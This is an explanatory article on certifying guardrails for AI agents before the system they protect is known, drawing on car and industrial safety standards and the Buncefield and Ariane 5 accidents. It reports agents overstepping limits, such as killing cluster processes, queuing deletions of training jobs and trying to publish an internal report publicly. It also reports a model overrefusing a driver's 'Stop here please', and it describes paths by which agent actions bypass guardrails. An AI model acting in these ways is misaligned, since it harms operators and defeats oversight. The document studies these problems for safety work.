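# Certifying a Safety Component for AI Agents Before Knowing the System It Will Protect

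## Certifying a safety component separately from its system

A safety component is a part of a system whose job is to stop the rest from causing harm. For example, nuclear power plants have protection systems, and most trading venues have processes meant to stop extreme price movements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, explain that a complex system is hard to vouch for as a whole, especially if it contains machine learning. They add that if a simpler monitor can detect when the system is close to an unsafe condition and act in time, engineers can concentrate their checking on the monitor and rely less on everything else.

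Companies now sell safety components for AI agents. The supplier builds the component and states what it guarantees, and an integrator builds it into a particular system that the supplier has usually never seen. Anyone certifying the component at the supplier's end therefore has to assess it against an assumed system. This is out-of-context certification, and carmakers and industrial equipment makers have had written procedures for it for many years. It is not obvious how much of their practice applies to agents.

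### Where a guardrail can sit

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling other software. The model is usually a large language model, and its developers give it tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's booking database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The agent runs in a loop. At each step, the model either calls a tool or writes to the user, and the tool's result is added to the text from which the model chooses its next step (Hong, She and colleagues, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, 2026).

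A guardrail is a component outside the agent that checks inputs, proposed actions or outputs and can block them. A monitor, as the term is used here, observes a system and raises an alarm or triggers a protective response. Microsoft's agent platform documentation lists four places for a check: the user's prompt, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft's open Agent Control Specification has eight, adding the agent's startup and shutdown and the moments just before and after each use of the model.

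Where a guardrail sits determines what it can prevent. A check on the prompt can stop an openly harmful request, but nobody knows yet what the agent will do with an innocent one. A check on the final output comes too late to save a file the agent deleted ten steps earlier. Most of the guardrails discussed below check the proposed tool call, which is the last point before the action takes effect. Some harms are visible only across several steps, such as when an agent copies a customer list, compresses it and attaches the archive to a message. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging the whole record of actions, together with evidence that others can check, rather than the model. But the record is complete only when the task is over, so such a check prevents harm only if it runs on the partial record during the task.

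A guardrail can check only the actions that pass through it, so even one that judges every call correctly gives no protection on a path that goes around it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and eight ways to place a control. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers receives the full content of each request, but it misses a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly, or a job that the agent hands to the computer's scheduler. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers nearly every path but receives no content, so it can register that a program sent data but not what the data were. Five of the 15 paths bypass every placement except the kernel. The experiments tested only four paths, so much of this comparison rests on analysis of the designs.

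### Rules, classifiers and judges

Guardrails also differ in how they reach a decision. The simplest kind is a fixed rule in ordinary program code. In an example from Hong and colleagues, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. Because the result follows from the code, an engineer can reason about every case in advance. *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes this furthest. Its guardrail is written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and comes with a proof that it admits a tool call only if a formal policy allows it.

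A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort cases into safe and unsafe. Its criteria are encoded in its numerical weights, where nobody can read them. A language model acting as judge is a general model that receives the criteria in its prompt. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares a general model given written criteria with a small model trained on those criteria until the prompt no longer had to state them. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a typical judge. The judge receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed tool call and a description of the tool, but not the agent's reasoning. It answers "allow" or "block", and the software treats an error or a timeout as a block.

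Classifiers and judges make a bad action less likely, whereas a rule can exclude it, and that difference is important to a certifier. Hong and colleagues examined 126 safety and security requirements for three agents (customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records) and found that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The share ranged from 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical records agent. The other requirements needed interpretation, such as one against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

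That is encouraging, but less so for a supplier who does not know the agent. All three agents had a narrow job and a short list of tools, and the rules depended on knowing both. For example, a rule against cancelling a flight already flown can only be written by someone who knows that the agent handles flights. Among the 55 test collections for general-purpose agents in the same study, none stated checkable rules that applied across tasks. The method that gives the firmest guarantee therefore also requires the most knowledge of the system, and a supplier selling to everybody will rely on classifiers and judges for much of the work.

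### A guardrail for an office agent

The example used from here on is a guardrail that a supplier sells for office agents, which read mail, file documents, update customer records and issue refunds. The guardrail reads each proposed tool call and the user request behind it, then allows or blocks the call before it runs. It combines fixed rules with a language-model judge and covers three kinds of harm: destructive file operations, data sent to outsiders, and business actions that are permitted but wrong.

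Anthropic uses a closely similar component in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow calls that can do little damage, such as reading a file, and a judge, which Anthropic calls a "classifier", reviews everything else. The judge receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision, or the tools' results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes some of the actions this guardrail has stopped inside the company. In one case, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive,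 then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

An action can be permitted but wrong. For example, the agent's login may cover a refund, the call may have the right form and the amount may be ordinary, but the agent still shouldn't pay it, perhaps because it has already done so. *LEANGUARD* lists what the right decision may depend on, including the state of the company's records, the agent's earlier actions and what the user has been shown, none of which need appear in the call itself.

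*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this difficulty by keeping each operation fixed and changing only the evidence of authorization. A refund, for example, might be proper under an active delegation but improper once someone has revoked it. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model with a fixed list of content-safety categories, allowed all 80 lawful requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other models, which received the policy in a form they could apply, judged all 160 correctly. The task is therefore feasible, but only for a guardrail that has the relevant policy and evidence, which the integrator has to supply in a real office.

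### Why one certificate for many agents

Suppliers want to build and test a component once, then sell it to many customers. The vendor TrueFoundry, for example, advertises guardrail rules that attach to the tool or model being called, so they cover every agent that calls it without setup for each agent. Suppliers would lose much of this advantage if every customer needed a fresh assessment.

Buyers also have reasons to want such a component. The main alternative is to have people approve each action, which they do badly. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, while Anthropic's guardrail stopped 937 of the same ones. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects, but the gap is very large.

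Few buyers can judge a guardrail for themselves. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) expect most casual users to rely on the wider community's judgment instead of evaluating a guardrail's code. They also point out that developers treat the inside of their agents as a trade secret, which leaves outsiders wanting assurance about a part they can inspect. Certificates provide that assurance, and a market for them exists. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security organisation, added a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1 to its public registry, so that companies can look up which providers hold it. But the Cloud Security Alliance explains that an AIUC-1 assessment begins by defining which agent systems it will cover, so the certificate applies to those named systems. The seller of a separate guardrail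 wants a certificate for the guardrail itself that is valid in whichever system it is installed.

### Counting demands

Four terms are enough to start measuring how good a guardrail is. A demand is an occasion on which harm would follow unless the safety component acted. The detection rate is the share of demands that the component catches in time. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes. The demand profile is how often a given system produces each kind of demand.

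Anthropic published percentages for its guardrail from three sets of tool calls. Turned into counts, they look like this:

| Tool calls | Number | Blocked | Let through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: real cases in which the agent overstepped the user's request | 52 | 43 | 9 | detection rate 83% |
| Harmful: artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 943 | 57 | detection rate 94% |
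| Harmless: ordinary calls by employees' agents | 10,000 | 40 | 9,960 | false alarm rate 0.4% |

The 1,052 harmful calls are the demands. The pooled detection rate is 94%, but that figure mostly reflects Anthropic's decision to generate a thousand artificial data leaks. For an agent whose demands were nine-tenths overstepping and one-tenth leaks, the same results would give about 84%. The overall detection rate depends on the mix of demands even if the rates for each kind of demand stay the same from agent to agent, which they may not. With only 52 cases of overstepping, the true miss rate for that kind of demand could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

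False alarms matter for safety as well as convenience. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a week is wrongly blocked 40 times, and Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions. They also show that a detection rate can be badly misleading by itself. One of their configurations blocked all 80 forbidden requests, a detection rate of 100%, but in 58 of those cases the model had failed to give a usable answer and the software had blocked the request by default. The same configuration completed only ten of the 80 lawful requests.

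### What "certified" may mean

A buyer may take "certified guardrail" to mean that the guardrail meets its specification, that its assumptions hold in the buyer's system, or that the resulting system is safe enough. Each of these claims needs different evidence from different people.

The supplier can largely establish alone, by proof or by testing, whether the component meets its specification. How much this shows about safety depends on the specification. Bloomfield and colleagues insist that meeting a set of requirements shows a safety property only if the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, use a factory robot to illustrate how a safety goal is translated into a requirement that a monitor can check. The goal is that the robot must not collide with a human, and the requirement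 is that the braking distance stays below the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. The translation works well there. In the office, the goal that no confidential data reach outsiders might become a rule that blocks mail to addresses outside the company. A guardrail could enforce that rule without error while the agent shared a confidential file through a public link.

An assumption of use is a condition that the surrounding system must meet for the component's guarantee to hold. For example, every tool call must pass through the guardrail, or the list of outside addresses must be up to date. Whether such conditions hold depends on the integrator's system. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of guardrails for agents, includes such conditions in its definition of "certified." The term means either that the guardrail enforces a policy, given that the basic judgments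 fed to it are correct, or that the risk stays under a bound, given explicit statistical assumptions.

Some assumptions can be proved technically. Jin and colleagues built a system in which secure hardware signs a statement that a particular guardrail ran when the agent produced its response. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety, and their experiments support the warning, since the content-safety guardrail they used caught only 54% of the unsafe material.

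A guardrail's certificate does not establish that the whole system is safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent's safety depends on its prompts, tools and environment as well as on the underlying model. The certificate covers none of these, nor does it cover the demand profile. Suppose two firms install the office guardrail, every assumption holds in both, and it catches 83% of demands in each. If one firm's agent produces ten demands a year and the other's produces a thousand, the first firm can expect about two misses a year and the second about 170. Whether even two are tolerable depends on whether a miss destroys, for example, a draft memo or the accounts, which the supplier also cannot know.

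## How carmakers and industrial suppliers certify parts out of context

Car companies buy much of their electronics from suppliers, who often sell the same part to several companies. A microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, may go into the power steering of one car and the door locks of another, and its maker has to finish the safety work before knowing about either. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment, treats a "compliant item" similarly.

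The guidance for cars, in clause 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), has one example each for a system, a hardware component and a software component. It shows how to follow rules meant for a complete car function when the supplier has only a piece of one. Part 10 only explains the standard, and where it conflicts with another part, the other part applies, so clause 9 doesn't exempt a supplier from any requirement.

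### The procedure, from scope to integration

A steering column lock, for example, locks the steering wheel of a parked car to prevent theft, but must never lock it while the car is moving. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German association of electrical manufacturers, analyses the software for such a lock. Suppose a supplier writes this software to sell to several carmakers.

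The supplier first sets the scope by defining what the part does, where it ends and what surrounds it. The lock software receives a request to lock and the car's speed, and it operates the switch that moves the lock. The speed comes over the car's internal network from another control unit, which is outside the supplier's scope although the lock depends on it.

Next, the supplier assumes the safety requirements by guessing what a carmaker would ask for. In an ordinary project, the carmaker's engineers study what could go wrong in the whole car, set safety goals and derive requirements for each part. For the lock, the obvious requirement is that it engages only when the car is stationary.

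Each safety requirement has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the developers must work. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the driver could still prevent the harm. A wheel that locks at speed could hurt people badly, in a common driving situation, with little the driver can do, and ZVEI's example uses ASIL D. The supplier must assume the level as well as the requirement. It loses customers if the assumed level is too low, but a higher level than customers need makes the part expensive.

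The supplier then develops the part as if a carmaker had issued the requirements. In ZVEI's safety analysis, engineers consider how each piece of the software could produce a wrong output. If the software reports a speed above zero when the car is parked, the lock stays open, which is safe. If it reports zero when the car is moving, the wheel locks. ZVEI's remedy is for the software to report zero only if the incoming message passes a checksum and has the right sequence number. These checks catch messages that the network has damaged or lost, but not a wrong speed that the other control unit calculated and sent correctly. ZVEI therefore requires the system's designers to provide a signal that already meets ASIL D when it arrives. A supplier working out of context has no such designers to consult, so it has to state this requirement as an assumption of use.

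According to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an article from the testing company Intertek, the supplier can verify the requirements and the design, test whether the part detects faults, and validate it against the assumed conditions. It cannot test the complete vehicle. It has to declare each step it leaves out, justify the omission and explain how the part remains safe. A supplier should also verify a configurable part in every possible configuration or argue why fewer are enough, according to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024). A part with twenty on/off settings can have more than a million configurations.

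The supplier produces two main documents. The safety case contains the argument and evidence that the part meets the assumed requirements. The safety manual lists those requirements, the assumptions of use and the integrator's duties.

According to ZVEI, an integrator putting the part into a car must derive the safety requirements from the actual system and compare them with the assumed ones. The integrator must also check that every assumption of use holds, deal elsewhere in the project with any requirement that the part does not cover, and follow the manual's instructions or justify each departure.

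### When the part and the car do not match

Suppose one carmaker's speed signal reaches only ASIL B. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) explains that when an assumption does not fit the new context, someone has to start an impact analysis. The carmaker may then change the system, for instance by adding an independent speed sensor. Or the supplier may change the part to check the speed against another signal, and repeat any verification the change affects. The carmaker may also be able to show that the gap does no harm in this car, perhaps because a mechanical catch holds the lock open unless the gear selector is in park. If nobody can close the gap or show that it is harmless, the part is unsuitable. Arguing that a gap is harmless is usually the cheapest option because nobody has to build anything, so assessors have reason to examine that argument with particular care.

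A part can also do more than the car needs. The supplier has developed the extra functions with full rigour, but this integrator doesn't want them. Removing them would create a special version and lose the advantage of qualifying one part for many projects. ISO 26262 therefore accepts deactivating them, and ZVEI describes how an integrator can show that nothing calls the unused functions, for example by measuring which functions the finished software reaches. The office guardrail might include a function for approving blocked calls, which a particular firm never uses. If the agent could still reach that function, it could approve its own calls.

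Software can also enter this procedure after it is written. *Certify the Uncertified* examines Jailhouse, a program that divides a computer into partitions running separate systems and was not developed for cars. It could still qualify if its development turned out to comply with ISO 26262, or after changes. The experiments tested whether one partition could disturb another, which was only a first step towards certification. A guardrail would be in the same position if its supplier considered certification after writing it.

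### Assumptions of use in practice

In its safety documentation, the chipmaker Microchip requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use. Even a chip's failure rate depends partly on the integrator. Microchip's "residual" rate, measured in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation), accounts for which circuits the customer uses and what share of failures the diagnostics catch.

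In ZVEI's steering lock analysis, the condition on the speed is "Signal must be provided with ASIL D at input interface". Meeting this condition can take a lot of work, because the integrator has to find out which control unit supplies the speed, obtain evidence that the unit reaches ASIL D (the strictest level), and check again whenever that unit's software changes.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a paper for the British standards body BSI, describes a different kind of condition, using the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. The images used to develop the system must be "sufficiently representative of images obtained by the video camera" in the car, including the type of camera and where it is mounted. An integrator who fits another camera, or moves the camera from the windscreen to the bumper, therefore has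 to show that the original images still represent those the system will receive.

Hawkins also requires the system to detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Choosing that distance involves assumptions about the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking. Suppose that the car needs one second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

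d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h the car stops in 46 metres, well within the limit. At 80 km/h it needs about 104 metres, so it passes the sign even if the detector works perfectly. Hawkins could start from a known vehicle. A supplier without one would have to put the speed and the braking into the safety manual, and the integrator would have to keep the car within them.

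### Compliant items in industry

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electronics in many industries. A compliant item is a part that its supplier claims meets the relevant clauses. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that companies can reuse these items in different sectors, and that outside organisations such as the German TÜVs often assess them, which is sometimes called safety certification.

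The division of work resembles the one for cars. The supplier specifies a function, develops it to a chosen level and hands over a manual, and the integrator compares the manual with what the plant needs. But industrial suppliers face firmer requirements for the safety manual. The draft third edition of part 2, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, contains a binding annex on safety manuals for compliant items. The matching draft of part 3, also from IEC (2025), adds requirements for software, including a clause that requires the supplier to justify the claims in the manual.

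IEC 61508 has its own safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. If a safety function faces no more than one demand a year, SIL 1 requires it to fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and SIL 4 on fewer than one in ten thousand. For more frequent demands, the limit is an hourly rate, which at SIL 1 is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The firm whose office guardrail misses about two of its ten demands a year would exceed that limit roughly twentyfold. A guardrail need not meet these levels, though, because most office mishaps are less serious than an explosion.

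A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, such as one that a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve perform together. A single part instead has a "systematic capability", which expresses how confident the integrator can be, given the supplier's methods, that design faults will not defeat the function, provided that the integrator follows the safety manual. Labelling one component "SIL 3 certified" blurs this distinction. IEC (2026) lists a clearer separation between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability among the main changes in the third edition.

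Failure rates are also harder to establish for software. Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails because it wears out, but software fails because of design faults that are present from the start. IEC's draft of part 2 states that nobody can in general calculate the probability of the failures these faults cause. The standard nevertheless allows a supplier to treat the target failure rate as achieved if it has met all the requirements, which rest on industrial experience and judgement. This is reasonable for conventional code, with which industry has decades of experience, and the same approach could extend to a guardrail's fixed rules. Industry has no comparable experience linking the way a supplier develops a language-model judge to the share of demands it will miss, so the supplier has to measure that share.

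### What the certificate covers

In both standards, the supplier's certificate covers a conditional claim, and the integrator has to establish the conditions. The work divides roughly as follows:

| Matter | Supplier | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Shows that the part meets the assumed ones | Shows that they match the real system's needs |
| Assumptions of use | Lists them in the safety manual | Shows that each one holds |
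| Configuration | Verifies every setting, or argues why fewer suffice | Uses a permitted setting and keeps unused functions off |
| Hardware failure rate | Calculates it for stated conditions | Adjusts it for actual use |
| Complete system | Cannot test it | Tests and validates it |

Intertek warns that if a carmaker violates the assumptions, the supplier's safety argument is no longer valid. The part may still work, but it has not been shown to work in that car.

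Buyers also need to know what kind of safety the supplier means. ZVEI distinguishes "silent" software, which does not interfere with the memory of other programs, from "explicitly safe" software, which fulfils particular safety requirements. A silent component can go through a rigorous assessment without protecting anyone. In the same way, a certificate for an AI agent's guardrail might show that it never crashes the agent or corrupts its files, but not that it stops harmful actions.

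Two certificates for the same ASIL may also represent different amounts of scrutiny, depending on who did the assessment. For higher ASILs, ISO 26262 requires an assessment by someone sufficiently independent of the development team. But ZVEI notes that no qualification scheme for assessors exists, so the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

### Criticism from practitioners

Engineers complained about the out-of-context procedure soon after ISO published the standard in 2011. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012) found that assumptions left the safety requirements ambiguous and made it hard to tell who was responsible for what. A chipmaker may sell to the maker of a control unit, who sells to the carmaker. A company in the middle is both an integrator and a supplier, and a vague assumption can pass along the whole chain. Schneider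 and colleagues proposed extensions to the procedure and tried them on software that controls electric motors.

*Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* (2015) criticises the standard for naming the SEooC concept without giving a systematic process for applying it. The paper offers a method for reusing parts and applies it to an electric parking system. Component makers as a whole were slow to adapt. In *Components taken out of context*, written before the standard's second edition of 2018, Rogerson reported that the electronics industry had only recently come to terms with the standard's implications.

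These replies show that a careful team can make the procedure work for one product. They don't show that another team would find the same assumptions. An unwritten assumption is the most dangerous kind because the integrator cannot check it. A standard can prescribe techniques for finding assumptions, but this leaves implicit the argument that those techniques find all of them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes making that argument explicit. The supplier would argue that it has considered every relevant aspect of how its part fits into the larger system, and the manufacturer would do the same for the setting in which people use that system. This gives an auditor something to dispute, though it can't guarantee completeness. Other researchers have proposed writing assumptions and guarantees as formal safety contracts, which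 removes ambiguity from the assumptions people have thought of.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 partly addresses how to divide the work. It has requirements for "interfaces within distributed developments", according to the draft that ISO put to a ballot in October 2026. Companies that develop a system together can agree in advance who does what, but a supplier working out of context often has no customer yet, so it has to allocate the work itself in its safety manual. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook the effort this leaves them, such as running the tests that the manual requires. A part that seems cheap because it is already certified may therefore be expensive to install.

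### New editions

Neither standard's new edition had appeared by early December 2026. On 14 October, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the third edition of ISO 26262 part 10, which contains the out-of-context guidance. In July, the consultancy Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecast that the new edition of ISO 26262 would be published in the second quarter of 2028. But Omnex had not expected this ballot until late 2027, so the new edition may come sooner.

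The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the third editions of parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Besides the clearer treatment of SILs, IEC lists more detailed requirements for competence and new requirements for the independence of the people who carry out safety assurance. Until the new editions are published, suppliers have to work to the 2018 edition for cars and the 2010 edition for industry.

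### Extending the practice to machine learning

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. This is a serious limitation for machine learning, because a stop-sign detector may miss a sign in fog even if its code has no bugs and its chip has no defects. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortfalls in performance, which it calls "functional insufficiencies".

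ISO 21448 has an out-of-context procedure too. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a car's path. The supplier documents its assumptions about how the carmaker will use the part. It can then derive from them which shortfalls matter and how often each may occur. The carmaker then checks the assumptions in the whole vehicle. This procedure suits a language-model judge better than the search for malfunctions, because the judge can miss a demand while running as its developers intended.

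In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in cars. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a step short of a full international standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision. According to ISO (2024), it focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It covers AI inside the vehicle and interactions with AI outside it. It does not cover how the outside AI is developed, although developers of that AI may use it as a reference where they have no guidance of their own. A language model that a car reaches over the internet would probably count as outside AI.

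Hawkins's stop-sign detector shows how the specification works. The safety analysis starts with the number of signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles and converts this into a permissible chance of missing any one sign. The conversion requires an estimate of how many signs the car will meet, called its demand profile. If one miss in 1,000 miles were acceptable, a car that met 100 signs over that distance could miss 1% of them, while a car that met 1,000 could miss only 0.1%. A supplier who doesn't know where the car will drive must assume a number of signs, and state that assumption, to derive the required detection rate.

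Training data also become part of the evidence. Hawkins describes a set of about 52,000 images from German roads, used for a car that will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that British roads don't have, check that the cameras are comparable, and add synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. Somebody still has to compare the collection with the list of British signs, because removing German signs doesn't add any missing British ones.

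ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to report the component's limitations. In Hawkins's tests, the chosen model kept its required accuracy up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used. An integrator can use such a limit, for example by making the car slow down or hand over control in thicker fog. A final validation must then confirm that the safety requirements are met once the AI is part of the larger system. The specification therefore adds training data and known weaknesses to the supplier's evidence but does not replace the integrator's work.

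### Language models in cars

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, June 2026) examines how well these standards apply to language models that help control a car. Traditionally, a carmaker could require a supplier to document a machine-learning component from data collection to final testing. It has no such control over a general-purpose model from an AI company, and little access to its technical details. In effect, the carmaker receives a part that was not developed to meet assumed automotive requirements and that lacks the safety manual the supplier of an out-of-context part would provide.

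Feakins and colleagues also found little help with value alignment, meaning whether a system's behaviour fits human values and intentions. ISO/PAS 8800 gives it a few short sections. One suggested measure is to specify the values, which for a language model means writing instructions in its prompt. They consider this unproven for safety-critical uses until someone tests it in the particular setting. Several branches of their safety argument for preventing delayed steering remained incomplete. One was the branch on the safety monitor, because it was unclear how such a monitor would operate.

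Feakins and colleagues then tested an open-source system called Talk2Drive, which turns a driver's spoken command into text and has a language model choose an action for the car. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action and 4.6 seconds at worst. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in the average time and 64 metres in the longest. The longest delay with Gemini 3 Flash Preview was 105 seconds. The sample was small and newer models have replaced all four, so the exact delays are weak evidence about current systems. But an integrator needs a limit on the longest delay, which an average does not provide.

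Feakins and colleagues also compared the models' choices with a simple keyword rule, and the models agreed with it in 57% to 70% of cases. They acknowledge that this agreement is a poor measure of safety because the rule itself could be wrong. The rule and all four models responded to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Feakins and colleagues interpret this as overrefusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request. Such an error is tolerable when someone wants help with a letter, but in a moving car it can cause an accident. A guardrail that blocks whenever it is unsure has the same problem, because its supplier assumes that doing nothing is safe. Blocking most refunds is safe, but blocking an instruction to brake is not, so the supplier has to state that assumption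 as an assumption of use.

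## Accidents in which a component's assumptions did not hold

An assumption of use can fail years after the supplier has delivered the part, in a system the supplier has never seen. The failure usually goes unnoticed until someone investigates an accident. Detailed public investigations show how this happened in three accidents, involving a switch at a fuel depot, a measuring unit in a rocket and the emergency brakes of a test car.

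### The padlock at Buncefield

Buncefield is a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. On Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from one of its tanks and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded just after six in the morning. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

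The tank had a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off alarms as the level rose. Above the highest alarm level was a separate switch, a safety component that was supposed to close the incoming pipelines if everything else failed. TAV Engineering supplied the switch, and a contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, ordered and installed it for the depot's operator, a joint venture between Total and Chevron. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in England and Wales, published the official account of what went wrong, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended.

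The switch was mechanical. When the fuel rose far enough, the tank's floating lid lifted a weight that hung from the switch. This moved a magnet, which triggered the shutdown. Staff could test the switch without overfilling the tank by raising a lever on it, which moved the magnet just as a full tank would. The lever also had a lower position for testing switches that other customers used to detect a low level, but this position disabled a switch meant to detect a high level.

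The switch therefore depended on the lever staying horizontal between tests, and a padlock was supposed to hold it there. In TAV's previous model, a notch had also held the lever in place, so the padlock only added security. A 1996 redesign removed the notch, leaving only the padlock to keep the lever from dropping. TAV's instructions told users to relock the lever after a test, but still described the padlock as a security feature and did not explain that the switch might fail without it.

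The COMAH Competent Authority found that TAV knew its switches were used at hazardous sites but did not make clear to its customers how important the padlock was. Apparently nobody at Motherwell knew, and its staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. The operator's staff did not know either. The investigators faulted all three companies. TAV should have asked what the switch was for, Motherwell should have obtained the information it lacked, and the operator, which could draw on the expertise of large oil companies, should have understood its own safety equipment.

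Motherwell installed the switch without the padlock in July 2004, to replace an older model that had failed. The companies treated the two models as equivalent, although the new one's test mechanism was visibly different. The operator's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out. After the periodic tests, staff left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. On the night of the accident, the gauge stuck at 3:05 and the tank overflowed at 5:37, without any warning from the gauge or the switch in between.

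The periodic tests could not have revealed the problem. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that a switch without its lock can appear to work normally when tested but be inoperative in normal use. A tester raises the lever, hears the alarm, records a pass and lets go of the lever, which may then drop and disable the switch. Inspecting the lever and its lock after every test would have been an effective check. Before installation, someone could also have asked TAV what each position of the lever did.

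TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. This is a better remedy than a clearer manual, because the switch no longer depends on anyone remembering the padlock. The lower position never had a use on this tank, and the car industry's rules require an integrator to deactivate unused functions of this kind.

The depot also needed the switch more often than it should have. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the supervisors relied on its alarms to know when to stop filling. Each time the gauge stuck during filling, the switch was more likely to be needed. Because the switch was often disabled, the depot also depended more heavily on the gauge. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, management never considered the two weaknesses together. Only the operator could have done so, because TAV could not have known how reliable the gauge was.

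A broken assumption in a part sold to many customers can endanger all of them. HSE first issued its alert in July 2006 because sites in Britain and other countries had switches of the same type. It told operators to check that the locking device was in place and, if they could not confirm that a switch worked, to use other measures such as close supervision. It also ordered the company then making the switches to send out revised instructions. The alert at first covered only switches with one kind of electrical contact. HSE extended it to some switches with another kind in June 2010, so even after a major investigation it took four years to establish which products shared the problem.

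A court fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each, and the operator £1.45 million. Total, which ran the site from day to day, had to pay £2.6 million. These amounts don't reliably show how much each company contributed to the accident, because English courts also consider what an offender can afford.

### A reused part in Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The failure began in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures how the rocket is pointing and moving and sends the results to the main computer. Its design and software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Although the unit was not a safety component, the case is relevant because engineers had qualified it separately, then relied on that qualification in a different rocket. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry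 board that Lions chaired.

One function of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. This function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software was written on the assumption that the number would never exceed that limit, and on Ariane 4 it never did.

The function had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed the launch team to restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, which the team did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets could share the same software, presumably because engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked.

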